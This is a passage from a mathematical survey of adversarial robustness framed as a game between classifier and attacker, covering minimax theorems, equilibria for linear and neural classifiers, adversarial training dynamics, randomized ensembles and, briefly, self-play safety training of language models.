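At equilibrium, the store always flags aggressive-looking apps and flags mild-looking ones half the time. The attacker submits a mild app with probability 0.4. Both kinds of app then give the attacker a payoff of 0, and the store's loss is its false alarm rate, $0.2+\tfrac12\cdot 0.8=0.6$. The best single classifier flags everything and has a worst-case loss of 1.

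Dritsoula and colleagues show that this pattern is general. With $n$ behaviours there are $2^n$ classifiers, but the defender loses nothing by mixing only among the $n+1$ that flag every behaviour whose reward exceeds some threshold. If the defender flags a behaviour with probability strictly between 0 and 1, the attacker chooses it in proportion to its frequency among honest users.

### Convex losses and linear classifiers

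*Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) studies an infinite game in which a spam filter's designer chooses a model's weights and a sender alters the emails. Each player minimizes their own objective, and the game need not be zero-sum. The paper gives conditions under which the game has a unique pure equilibrium. In outline, both players choose from compact convex sets, both losses are smooth and convex, and each player's objective includes a penalty, on large weights or on large changes to the emails, that is strong enough to outweigh the conflict between the losses.

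These conditions exclude most zero-sum games. If the sender's loss is the negative of the filter's, both losses can be convex in the model's score only if they are linear. A zero-sum game with a nonlinear convex loss needs a different argument.

Take a linear classifier with score $w\cdot x$ and loss $\varphi(y\,w\cdot x)$, where $\varphi$ is convex and never increases. An example is the hinge loss, $\varphi(m)=\max(0,1-m)$. The quantity $m=y\,w\cdot x$ is the margin, which is positive when the answer is correct. Suppose that the attacker may add a perturbation $\delta$ that changes each coordinate by at most $\varepsilon$. The margin then changes by

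$$y\,w\cdot\delta=\sum_i y\,w_i\delta_i\;\ge\;-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|,$$

with equality when $\delta_i=-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$ for every $i$. This is the worst perturbation, and the worst-case loss is

$$\max_{\delta}\varphi\big(y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)\big)=\varphi\big(y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_1\big),$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Small changes add up. If 1,000 features each have weight 0.01, changing every feature by 0.1 lowers the margin by 1, enough to raise the hinge loss from 0 to 1.

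The worst perturbation does not depend on $x$, so the attacker shifts every member of a class in the same direction. The worst-case loss is convex in $w$ because the expression inside $\varphi$ is concave in $w$ and $\varphi$ is nonincreasing. The defender's min-max problem is therefore an ordinary convex minimization.

Sion's theorem also requires the payoff to be quasi-concave in the attack. The loss on a single example meets this condition because it depends on $\delta$ only through $y\,w\cdot\delta$. The perturbations that raise the loss to at least a given level are those on one side of a hyperplane, which form a convex set.

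The total loss over several examples need not be quasi-concave in the attack. Suppose two examples on a line each have a margin of 2, with $w=1$, the hinge loss and an attack budget of 2. Moving only the first example by 2 raises the total loss from 0 to 1, and so does moving only the second. The average of these two attacks moves each example by 1, so both margins are 1 and the total loss is 0.

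The problem disappears if the attacker chooses a distribution $Q$ of perturbed data. The average of the two attacks then moves half of each example's mass by the full distance and leaves the other half in place, which gives a loss of 1. In general, the expected loss is linear in $Q$. Meunier and colleagues also prove that the set $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)$ of reachable distributions is convex and compact if every closed ball in the input space is compact, as it is in Euclidean space.

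Sion's theorem then applies, at least for bounded data, because the attacker's strategy set is compact, and the value of the game is the same whichever player moves first. The defender does not need to randomize because the loss is convex in $w$. If the weights are bounded, or the loss includes a penalty proportional to $\|w\|_2^2$, an optimal $w$ also exists, and the game has an equilibrium in which the defender uses a single linear classifier.

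### Sion's conditions for a network

A network's loss is not quasi-convex in its weights. Consider a network with two hidden units,

$$f(x)=v_1\max(0,u_1x)+v_2\max(0,u_2x).$$

With $u=(1,-1)$ and $v=(1,-1)$, the network computes $f(x)=x$. Swapping the two units gives $u=(-1,1)$ and $v=(-1,1)$, which compute the same function. Halfway between these two settings, all the weights are zero, and so is the score. If the correct label is the sign of $x$, both original networks classify every non-zero input correctly, but the halfway network gets every input wrong. In larger networks too, swapping two hidden units along with their connections never changes the output.

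One could instead treat the function that the network computes as the defender's strategy. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* that many payoffs that are not convex in the weights are convex in the function. Cross-entropy, for instance, is convex in the scores. But the set of functions the network can compute is not convex. A network with one hidden unit of the kind above has at most one kink in its graph, and the average of two such networks can have two. Also, the 0-1 loss over several examples is not quasi-convex even in the function. In the three-point example, averaging the scores of $f_1$ and $f_2$ doubled the clean risk.

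Mixing over classifiers solves all of these problems on the defender's side, because the expected loss is linear in the mixture for any architecture and any loss, and the mixtures form a convex set.

The loss need not be quasi-concave in the attacker's perturbation, even for a single example. The network $f(x)=1-\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$ computes $1-|x|$. If an input at 0 has label $+1$ and the budget is 2, the attacker can cause an error by moving the input to $-2$ or $2$, but not by leaving it at the midpoint, 0. Randomizing restores the condition here too, because the expected loss is linear in $Q$ for any network.

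Mixing does not fix the remaining two failures, which are unbounded weights and the jump in the 0-1 loss. Suppose that class $+1$ is at $x = 1$ and class $-1$ is at $x = -1$, the adversary can move each point by at most 1/2, and the score is $wx$. With cross-entropy, the worst-case loss is $\log(1+e^{-w/2})$ for positive $w$. It approaches 0 as $w$ grows, but no finite weight or mixture of finite weights reaches 0. The defender's strategy set is not compact, so the set of mixtures over it is not compact either. Bounding the weights solves this, as Gidel and colleagues note, and so does penalizing large weights.

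The 0-1 loss is discontinuous in the weights as well as in the input. With the same score $wx$, a point at 1 with label $+1$ is classified correctly for every $w>0$ but counts as an error at $w=0$. The loss therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as $w$ decreases to 0, so it lacks the lower semicontinuity in the weights that Sion's theorem requires when the defender's set is the compact one. Mixtures have the same problem, because a mixture that puts all its probability on one small $w$ has the same loss as that single classifier.

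Neither failure prevents the min-max and max-min values from being equal when both players can randomize, because compactness and semicontinuity on the attacker's side are enough. Meunier and colleagues assume only that the loss is bounded, measurable and upper semicontinuous in the input. The 0-1 loss meets these conditions if the network's activation functions are continuous. The duality gap is then zero even with unbounded weights, although the defender may have no optimal mixed strategy. If the defender must deploy a single network, the gap may be positive.

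### A minimax theorem for single networks

The functions that networks of a fixed size can compute do not form a convex set, but a larger network can compute the average of several smaller ones. If $K$ networks with $p$ weights each have no connections between them, and a final layer averages their outputs, the result is one network with $Kp$ weights. A single network might therefore still come close to an equilibrium, and Gidel and colleagues prove a theorem based on this idea.

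The proof has three steps. First, it lets each player choose averages or mixtures of the available models, meaning the functions or distributions that the networks represent. If the sets of models are compact, Sion's theorem gives this enlarged game a value. Second, each player can come within $\delta$ of that value with a finite combination of models. The number of models needed grows roughly as the number of weights per model divided by $\delta^2$. Third, one larger network replaces each combination.

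The result is a pair of networks with $p$ weights each that form an approximate equilibrium against smaller opponents. Apart from a small term that shrinks as the bound $R$ on the weights grows, neither player can gain more than $\delta$ by switching to a network with $p_\delta$ weights, where

$$p_\delta\ge C\,\delta\sqrt{\frac{p}{\log(R\sqrt{p}/\delta)}}$$

and $C$ does not depend on $p$. This guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. Leaving out the constant and the logarithm, a network with 100 million weights and $\delta=0.01$ is protected only against opponents with about 100 weights.

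The theorem also requires the payoff to be linear in each player's model and not to change too fast with the models or the weights. A player who chooses a distribution must generate it with a network of rectified linear units, like those above, that takes a single random number as input. The theorem applies to some generative models and to games such as Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide soldiers among battlefields. In an experiment on Blotto, Gidel and colleagues trained one pair of small networks and found that a best-responding opponent gained less as training went on. Those networks had 16 random inputs rather than one, so the theorem does not cover them.

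Adversarial classification only partly fits these assumptions. The expected loss is linear in the attacker's distribution, but cross-entropy is not linear in the classifier's scores. Replacing cross-entropy with the probability of error of a probabilistic classifier removes this obstacle, because that probability is linear in the classifier's output probabilities. The assumptions also require the attacker to generate the attack with a network of limited size, whereas real attackers can search for a separate perturbation of each input. Gidel and colleagues suggest that a solution in which one player commits first may be more meaningful for adversarial training.

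### Why an equilibrium can exist and still be hard to find

Even when an equilibrium exists, training may not find it. Take the payoff $xy$, where one player chooses $x$ to minimize it and the other chooses $y$ to maximize it. The only equilibrium is $x=y=0$. In gradient descent-ascent, both players take a step of size $\eta$ along their own gradient at the same time:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_t.$$

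Squaring and adding gives

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2).$$

The distance from the equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ at every step, however small $\eta$ is. With $\eta=0.1$, it grows about 145-fold in 1,000 steps. If the second player instead responds to the updated $x_{t+1}$ and $\eta$ is small, the path circles the equilibrium without converging to it.

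The payoff $xy$ is linear in each variable, so non-convexity does not cause the failure. When strategies are bounded, the average play of some learning rules approaches an equilibrium even while the current strategies cycle. For networks, however, averaging the play means keeping a mixture of many past networks. Averaging their weights would not work, as the example with two hidden units shows.

When the payoff is not convex-concave, the usual fallback is a local equilibrium, where neither player can gain by a small deviation. Some games do not have one. An example is the earlier payoff $\sin(x+y)$, now with $x$ and $y$ ranging over all real numbers. At a local equilibrium both slopes must be zero, so $\sin(x+y)$ must be $1$ or $-1$. At $1$ the minimizer gains by a small move in either direction, and at $-1$ the maximizer does.

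In *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020) proposed a weaker notion that depends on who moves first. At a local minimax point, $y$ is a local maximum for the current $x$, and the minimizer cannot gain by a small change in $x$ if the maximizer can respond with a small change in $y$. In the example, every point with $\sin(x+y)=1$ qualifies, because the maximizer can undo any small change in $x$. The payoff at these points equals the min-max value. Jin and colleagues showed that if the maximizer learns much faster than the minimizer, the stable limits of gradient descent-ascent are local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases. They also showed that local minimax points may not exist, and that a global min-max solution need not be a local minimax point.

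Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2021), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, showed that even approximate local solutions can be hard to compute. They studied smooth payoffs with linear constraints, at an accuracy for which a solution always exists. Finding one is complete for PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast general algorithm. Any method that uses only values and gradients of the payoff needs exponentially many evaluations in the worst case. By contrast, gradient descent finds an approximate stationary point of a smooth function in polynomially many steps. The hardness proof uses constraints that link the two players' choices. In adversarial training, the attacker's budget does not depend on the network's weights, so the theorem does not directly show that adversarial training is hard.

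### What Danskin's theorem says about adversarial training

Adversarial training differs from gradient descent-ascent in that the attacker searches for a nearly optimal perturbation before each update of the weights. Madry and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, justified this procedure with a theorem of the mathematician John Danskin. Let $L(\theta,x')$ be the loss with weights $\theta$ on a perturbed input $x'$, and let $\Phi(\theta)=\max_{x'}L(\theta,x')$ be the worst-case loss over a compact set of perturbed inputs. Suppose that $L$ is continuous and its gradient in $\theta$ is continuous in both arguments. If only one input $x^*$ attains the maximum, then

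$$\nabla\Phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x^*).$$

The trainer can therefore find $x^*$, hold it fixed, and take an ordinary gradient step on the loss at $x^*$. A small enough step lowers the worst-case loss unless the gradient is zero.

When several inputs tie for the maximum, moving against the gradient at one of them can raise the worst-case loss. Madry and colleagues inferred that the gradient at any maximizer gives a direction of descent, but this is false in the following example. Let the worst-case loss be $\Phi(\theta)=\max_{-1\le s\le1}(\theta_1+2s\theta_2)=\theta_1+2|\theta_2|$. When $\theta_2=0$, every $s$ is a maximizer. A trainer who uses $s=1$ computes the gradient $(1,2)$ and moves by $-t(1,2)$, where $t>0$. This lowers $\theta_1$ by $t$ but raises $2|\theta_2|$ by $4t$, so the worst-case loss rises by $3t$. Lowering $\theta_1$ alone would have reduced it. Ties are likely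 near a good defence, because a trainer who weakens the strongest attack eventually makes another attack equally strong.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker has found a global maximum. For a linear classifier the closed form provides one, but for a network, gradient search may stop at a local maximum. Madry and colleagues found that searches from many random starting points reached similar losses. This is encouraging, but the searches could all have missed a much worse perturbation. The gradient with respect to the weights is also discontinuous at the kinks of a rectified linear network, and the theorem does not cover the 0-1 loss, whose gradient is zero wherever it exists.

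Finally, a direction of descent for $\Phi$ does not guarantee that training reaches the global minimum of $\Phi$. A network that attained this minimum would solve the min-max problem, making it the best single network for a defender who moves first, but it might not be part of an equilibrium.

### Alternating best responses

Danskin's theorem concerns a small step after each attack. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) instead studies a trainer who completely refits the classifier to each new set of attacked data. The classifiers are linear and are trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on large weights. Given the label $y$, the features are independent and feature $i$ has mean $y\mu_i$. The paper calls a feature non-robust if $|\mu_i|\le\varepsilon$, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse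 its relation to the label.

If a feature has $\mu=0.01$ and the attacker's budget is 0.02, a classifier trained on clean data gives the feature a positive weight. The attacker then shifts its mean for class $+1$ from 0.01 to $-0.01$, and the refitted classifier gives it a negative weight. Next, the attacker shifts the original data the other way, to a mean of 0.03, and the weight becomes positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that with enough non-robust features and a strong enough penalty, a substantial part of the total weight keeps changing sign in this way, and the classifier never converges.

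The game nevertheless has a pure equilibrium, as the argument for linear classifiers would suggest, and Balcan and colleagues construct one. The attacker shifts each robust feature towards the other class by the full budget, but shifts each non-robust feature only until its mean is zero. The best classifier on these data gives the non-robust features no weight, so the attacker gains nothing by shifting them further. The attacker must stop at zero because a full shift would make the non-robust features predictive again, with the opposite sign. Balcan and colleagues also prove that every equilibrium has the same classifier.

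This is consistent with Pinot and colleagues' result that their game has no pure equilibrium, because the penalty in that game makes the attacker move a point only if doing so changes the classifier's answer, whereas the attacker in Balcan and colleagues' game may move points freely.

In a simulation with 2,000 features, Balcan and colleagues found that alternating best responses produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack. Minimizing the closed-form worst-case loss directly gave 70% accuracy on both clean and attacked data, the same rate at which the one robust feature agreed with the label. They also trained linear classifiers to distinguish the handwritten digits 0 and 1 with an attack budget of 64/255. After ten rounds, accuracy under attack was about 80% with the direct method and 20% with the alternating method.

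With one gradient step on each new attack, the two methods performed similarly. Compared with one step, two steps lowered the alternating method's accuracy under attack by about 10 percentage points, and three lowered it by almost 20. Adversarial training of networks usually takes one step per attack, so the oscillation suggests that fitting each attack too closely is risky, but does not show that standard training must fail. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) noted that equilibrium analyses of adversarial training had so far covered only toy models, such as linear classifiers with Gaussian features. It traced a related problem in deep networks, the loss of robustness on test data late in training, to networks memorizing non-robust features after the learning rate drops.

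### Self-play with language models

Recent work trains language models against an attacker that writes harmful or deceptive prompts, but its safety theorems assume an equilibrium and do not prove that training reaches one. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained one model to play both roles. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely. If it did not, the attacker would always send a prompt that draws an unsafe answer, and the defender would do better to refuse everything. They state that the theorem does not guarantee convergence. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, used separate models for the two roles and a stronger notion of equilibrium, in which the defender responds optimally to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends.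 They assume for simplicity that the equilibrium is unique, call its exact computation generally intractable, and approximate it by updating the two models in turn. If prompts and answers have bounded length, the zero-sum version is a finite game, so an equilibrium exists among all possible policies. A model of fixed size may be unable to represent it, however. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that the attacker's and defender's goals are not exact opposites, in which case the zero-sum minimax theorems do not apply. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports stable self-play between an attacker and a varied group of defender models, but stable training does not establish that either side has reached a best response.

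## How mixed strategies restore the equality, and how mixtures are computed

Meunier and colleagues proved that the duality gap is zero for any set of classifiers, including neural networks, when both players can randomize. Their proof treats an attack as a point in a compact convex set of distributions, so that a minimax theorem applies, but it does not construct the defender's mixture. Some algorithms for finding such a mixture need a nearly optimal attack on the current mixture at every step, which is itself hard to find. Others use random perturbations or a fixed list of attacks instead, and these may miss the worst attack.

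The theorem holds for any bounded, measurable loss that is upper semicontinuous in the input, provided that closed balls in the input space are compact. Below, the loss lies between 0 and a bound $M$.

### Couplings and the ∞-Wasserstein ball

A coupling of two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is a joint distribution $\gamma$ whose marginals are $P$ and $Q$. It can be read as a plan for turning $P$ into $Q$. Here, each draw from $\gamma$ pairs an original example $(x,y)$ with its altered version $(x',y')$. If all the data are at 0 and the attacker moves 70% of the mass to 1 and the rest to $-1$, the coupling puts mass 0.7 on the pair $(0,1)$ and 0.3 on the pair $(0,-1)$.

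The attacker can reach $Q$ if some coupling never moves an input farther than $\varepsilon$ and never changes a label:

$$\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)=\{Q:\text{ some coupling } \gamma \text{ of } P \text{ and } Q \text{ has } d(x,x')\le\varepsilon \text{ and } y=y' \text{ with probability } 1\}.$$

The ∞-Wasserstein distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the smallest $r$ for which some coupling moves no mass farther than $r$. If examples with different labels count as infinitely far apart, $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)$ is the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $P$ in this distance.

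Some earlier work on adversarial examples used Wasserstein balls, which limit only the average distance that inputs move, so an attacker could leave 99% of the inputs alone and move the remaining 1% by $100\varepsilon$. Meunier and colleagues instead set the cost of a move to 0 if it is within the budget and keeps the label, and to infinity otherwise. Any plan with finite average cost then makes forbidden moves with probability zero. This makes adversarial risk an exact case of distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the loss on the worst distribution near the data.

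### The proof

The set $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)$ is convex because one can average couplings. If $\gamma_1$ turns $P$ into $Q_1$ and $\gamma_2$ turns $P$ into $Q_2$, then $w\gamma_1+(1-w)\gamma_2$ turns $P$ into $wQ_1+(1-w)Q_2$ and still moves no mass farther than $\varepsilon$. Attacks that send each input to a single destination are not closed under averaging, because the average of "move everything left" and "move everything right" splits the mass at each point.

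The set $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)$ is also compact under weak convergence, in which distributions converge if the average of every bounded continuous function converges. The main risk is that mass escapes to infinity, as it does in the larger-number game, but the budget prevents this. For any $\eta>0$, some compact set $K$ holds at least $1-\eta$ of the mass of $P$. The points within $\varepsilon$ of $K$ also form a compact set, and every $Q$ in $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)$ puts at least $1-\eta$ of its mass there. By Prokhorov's theorem, every sequence of such distributions has a convergent subsequence. The limit is also within the attacker's reach. The couplings have a convergent subsequence too, and the pairs with $d(x,x')\le\varepsilon$ and $y=y'$ form a closed set, so the limiting coupling contains only permitted moves.

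Next, let $g(x,y)$ be the average loss of a fixed mixture $\mu$ at $(x,y)$. No attack can raise the loss at an example above the maximum of $g$ over the ball around it, so averaging over the coupling gives $R(\mu,Q)\le R_\varepsilon(\mu)$ for every $Q$ in $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)$. Some $Q$ attains this bound. Since $g$ averages bounded upper semicontinuous functions, it is upper semicontinuous and has a maximum on each ball. A measurable selection theorem lets the attacker choose a maximizing point for every example so that the choices form a measurable map. Moving the data by this map gives the required $Q$, so an attacker who knows the mixture gains nothing by randomizing.

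The payoff $R(\mu,Q)$ is linear in $\mu$ and in $Q$, because it averages the loss over both. It is also upper semicontinuous in $Q$. A version of Fan's theorem, with the attacker's set as the compact side, then gives

$$\inf_{\mu}\max_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)}R(\mu,Q)=\max_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)}\inf_{\mu}R(\mu,Q).$$

Meunier and colleagues note that the same equality holds for other compact Wasserstein balls, so the theorem does not require a strict limit on how far each input can be perturbed.

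### Which player has an optimal strategy

The attacker always has an optimal distribution $Q^*$, because the attacker's set is compact and the payoff is upper semicontinuous in $Q$.

The defender has an optimal mixture if the hypothesis set is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the classifier, because the mixtures then form a compact set on which the adversarial risk is lower semicontinuous. Cross-entropy is lower semicontinuous for ordinary networks, but the previous section showed that the 0-1 loss is not. This theorem therefore doesn't guarantee an optimal mixture for the 0-1 loss, even if the network's weights are bounded. If the defender mixes over a finite list of classifiers, an optimal mixture does exist, including for the 0-1 loss, because the adversarial risk is a continuous function of finitely many probabilities.

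Even if the defender has no optimal mixture, the game has a $\delta$-approximate equilibrium for every $\delta>0$, as does any zero-sum game with a value. The attacker plays $Q^*$, and the defender plays a mixture whose adversarial risk is within $\delta$ of the value.

### An attack chosen in advance

Suppose the value of the game is 0.4. The attacker can fix a distribution $Q^*$ before seeing the classifier, and every classifier in the hypothesis set, mixed or not, will have an error of at least 0.4 on it. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, the defender has a mixture whose error is at most $0.4 + \varepsilon$, even against an attack designed for that mixture. An attacker who knows the best mixture therefore does no more harm than one who chooses $Q^*$ without seeing it.

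This holds only against a defender who plays well. A poor classifier can have a much higher error under an attack fitted to it than under $Q^*$, as $f_1$ did in the three-point example. The attacker also needs to know the data distribution and the hypothesis set, and must usually randomize. So the theorem shows that if the value is high, some randomized attack does well against every classifier in the set, but it doesn't imply that an adversarial example made for one network will fool another.

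### Reweighting a fixed set of classifiers

The simplest computational problem starts with $L$ trained classifiers and looks for the best probabilities $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_L$. For a fixed attack the risk is linear in $\lambda$. The adversarial risk is the maximum of these linear functions over all attacks, so it is convex, and Meunier and colleagues minimize it with a projected subgradient method. Each step has three parts:

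1. Find a best attack on the current mixture.
2. Record the loss of each classifier under that attack, which gives a vector $g$.
3. Replace $\lambda$ by $\lambda-\eta g$, and project the result back onto the set of probability vectors.

The method thus takes probability away from the classifiers that the attack fools most. In the earlier game, classifier 1 has errors 0.1 and 0.6 under the two attacks, and classifier 2 has errors 0.5 and 0.2. With equal weights, the second attack is worse and $g=(0.6,0.2)$. A step with $\eta=0.1$ gives $(0.44,0.48)$, and the projection adds 0.04 to each entry to give $(0.48,0.52)$. After seven steps the first weight is 0.36. The first attack is now worse, so the weight rises to 0.38 and then alternates between these two numbers. The optimal weight is 0.375. The adversarial risk starts at 0.4 and, once the weights alternate, stays at or below 0.356, close to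 the game's value of 0.35.

For $T$ steps with $\eta=2/(M\sqrt{LT})$, the guarantee is

$$\min_{t\le T}R_\varepsilon(\lambda_t)-\min_\lambda R_\varepsilon(\lambda)\;\le\;2\delta+\frac{2M\sqrt{L}}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $\delta$ is the error of the attack, defined below. The proof tracks the squared distance from $\lambda_t$ to the best weights. Each step reduces it by at least $2\eta$ times the excess risk, except for an error of at most $4\eta\delta+\eta^2M^2L$. The distance can't become negative, so the excess risk can't stay large for long.

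With $M=1$, four classifiers and perfect attacks, the bound is $4/\sqrt{T}$. An error of 0.05 therefore needs $T=6{,}400$ steps, each with a new attack on the whole training set. The number of steps grows in proportion to $L$, so the same accuracy with 1,000 classifiers would need 1.6 million steps.

An earlier method depends much less on the number of classifiers. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, used multiplicative weights, which multiplies each classifier's probability by $(1-\beta)^{\text{loss}}$ after every attack and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With $n$ classifiers, the average of the defender's mixtures and the average of the attacks come within $\delta$ of the game's value after on the order of $\ln n/\delta^2$ rounds. Ignoring the constant factor, reaching an error of 0.05 takes about 550 rounds for four classifiers and 2,800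 rounds for 1,000 classifiers.

Perdomo and Singer were mainly interested in the attacker's half of the solution. They attacked five pretrained networks on 100 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each image, they took the accuracy of the network that most often classified it correctly under attack, then averaged these accuracies over the images. The average was 99% for the best attack built on a single network and 55% for an attack on the average of the five networks' scores. An attack on the evenly weighted mixture lowered it to 36%, and multiplicative weights lowered it to 24%. In a test on handwritten digits with linear classifiers, for which they could compute exact best responses, the corresponding fall was from 30% to 17%, which measures how much the attacker gained by randomizing.

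However, they solved a separate game for each image, which allows the defender to use different weights on different images. Suppose the attacker can fool only classifier 1 on one image and only classifier 2 on another. A defender who chooses a classifier for each image never errs, but one who uses the same mixture for both has an average error of 1/2, whatever the weights. The image-by-image figures can therefore understate how well the attacker does in the game of Meunier and colleagues. The algorithm also works for that game if all images share one set of weights.

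### The cost of finding the worst attack

Both guarantees assume an oracle, a subroutine that returns an optimal or nearly optimal attack on any mixture. In the subgradient bound, $\delta$ is the maximum allowed difference between each classifier's loss under the returned attack and its loss under an optimal attack. The bound counts calls to the oracle but not the computation within each call.

That work can be very large even for linear classifiers. Take an input at the origin with label $+1$ and classifiers with scores $\theta_k\cdot x$. A perturbation $\tau$ gives classifier $k$'s score the wrong sign if $\theta_k\cdot\tau<0$. To fool as many classifiers as possible, the attacker must choose $\tau$ to put as many of the vectors $\theta_k$ as possible on one side of a hyperplane. This is the problem of fitting a linear classifier with the fewest errors, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm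 solves it efficiently in general. Meunier and colleagues give this argument but count a score of zero as an error. The attacker could then fool every classifier by leaving the input at the origin, where every score is zero, so the argument needs the strict inequality.

Perdomo and Singer give a separate hardness proof and also show that the problem is easier for a fixed number of linear classifiers. With $n$ classifiers and $k$ labels, the classifiers' predictions divide the input space into at most $k^n$ regions (32 for five classifiers and two labels), and the loss of a mixture is constant on each. For linear classifiers the regions are convex, so an attacker can find the nearest point of each region by convex optimization and then choose the most damaging region within the budget. This takes time polynomial in the input dimension if the number of classifiers is fixed, but the number of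 regions can grow exponentially if the number of classifiers grows with the dimension.

Perdomo and Singer also replaced the count of errors with a convex loss that is zero exactly when a classifier errs. Gradient descent on the weighted sum of these losses approaches a perturbation that fools every linear classifier, if one exists within the budget. This guarantee does not hold for networks, because the regions are not convex. In practice the attacker runs a gradient search on the average loss of the mixture, and nobody knows how large $\delta$ is. A weak search makes the mixture appear more robust than it is, and the algorithm then adjusts the weights to the wrong attacks. Later attacks reduced the measured robustness of some randomized ensembles.

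### The entropic relaxation

Meunier and colleagues also proposed a method that avoids the oracle by smoothing the attacker's choice. The attacker pays a penalty, weighted by $\alpha$, for concentrating on a few perturbations. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, between the attack and a reference distribution $U$ on the allowed perturbations. For one example, with $g(x')$ the average loss of the mixture at $x'$, the maximum of $g$ then becomes

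$$\alpha\log\int e^{g(x')/\alpha}\,dU(x').$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this expression approaches the maximum. Suppose one in ten perturbations always causes an error and the other nine never do. The maximum is 1, and the smoothed value is 0.16 for $\alpha=1$, 0.77 for $\alpha=0.1$ and 0.98 for $\alpha=0.01$. The method estimates the integral by sampling $m$ perturbations of each input. The resulting problem is smooth and convex in the weights, and accelerated gradient descent solves it with an error of order $1/T^2$ after $T$ steps.

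The difficulty is now in the sampling. For $L$ classifiers, the bound on the sampling error is of order $Me^{M/\alpha}\sqrt{\log L/m}$. With $M=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the exponential factor is about 22,000. If we ignore the constant, guaranteeing an error of 0.05 with four classifiers takes about 270 billion samples for each input. The true error may be far smaller than this bound, but random sampling is a poor way to find adversarial examples in high dimensions, where they can occupy a tiny part of the ball. A larger $\alpha$ needs fewer samples but underestimates the attacker's strength.

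In two dimensions, random sampling can simulate the attacker. Meunier and colleagues drew 1,000 points from a blurred version of the three-point example, with a Gaussian cloud for class $-1$ between two clouds for class $+1$, each centred a distance of 3 away. They generated ten random linear classifiers and tried 1,000 random perturbations of each point. The best mixture had a lower adversarial risk than the best single classifier once the attacker's budget exceeded 2.

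### A finite table of attacks and defences

A defender can avoid searching over perturbations by listing particular attacks. Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured the accuracy of every listed defence under every listed attack and solved the resulting matrix game by linear programming. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, they used seven defences and 28 attacks, of which seven targeted a single defence each and 21 targeted a different pair each. The defences included adversarially trained networks, random image transformations and networks with unusual architectures. Some of the mixed strategies also drew groups of defences that voted on the label.

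They used 800 images to fill in the table and another 200 to test the solution. The mixture was 63.5% accurate under the worst attack in the list, compared with 50% for the best single defence. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the mixture reached 44.5% and the best single defence 10.6%. Mixing should help most when adversarial examples for one defence seldom fool the others, as was the case here, where the average transfer rate was about 22%.

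These figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, because the full game allows every perturbation within the budget and removing strategies from the attacker can only help the defender. None of the 28 attacks targeted more than two defences at once, although the mixture could draw on seven. Rathbun and colleagues also scored each attack over all the test images, whereas a real attacker could pick the best of the 28 for each image. The linear programme gives an exact equilibrium of the table, but it gives little information about attacks the table leaves out.

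### Training the networks together with their weights

Reweighting cannot do much if every classifier in the pool fails under the same attack, so Meunier and colleagues also trained the networks themselves. Their heuristic repeatedly attacks the current mixture and updates one randomly chosen network on the attacked images. It also periodically updates the mixture's weights. With one network, it reduces to ordinary adversarial training.

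In 2021, Meunier and colleagues trained one to four copies of ResNet18, a medium-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The mixtures' robust accuracy was just over one percentage point higher than a single network's, with no loss of clean accuracy. Compared with a single network, training took about four times as long with two networks, eight times with three and twelve times with four. Each result came from the better of two runs, and Meunier and colleagues cautioned that the experiments were too computationally demanding to support precise conclusions.

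In a further test with five networks, a 20-step gradient attack made the mixture look most robust at epoch 198, near the end of training. Under a stronger 100-step attack, its accuracy was only 45.3% at epoch 198, compared with 47.6% at epoch 101, so a defender relying on the weaker attack would have chosen the worse mixture.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, proposed a method with a convergence theorem, called Fully Randomized Adversarial Training (FRAT). It keeps a mixture of $K$ networks with parameters $\theta_j$ and weights $w_j$. If $\ell_j$ is the average loss of network $j$ on the current attacked images, each update is

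$$\theta_j\leftarrow\theta_j-\eta\,\nabla\ell_j,\qquad w_j\leftarrow\frac{w_je^{-\eta'\ell_j}}{\sum_i w_ie^{-\eta'\ell_i}}.$$

The first part is ordinary gradient training and the second is a form of multiplicative weights. The attacker uses the entropic penalty with weight $\beta$, so its best response is to draw each perturbed input $x'$ with probability density proportional to $e^{g(x')/\beta}$, where $g$ is now the average loss over the defender's past mixtures. FRAT approximates these draws by adding random noise to each step of a gradient search, which takes about as much computation as a normal attack.

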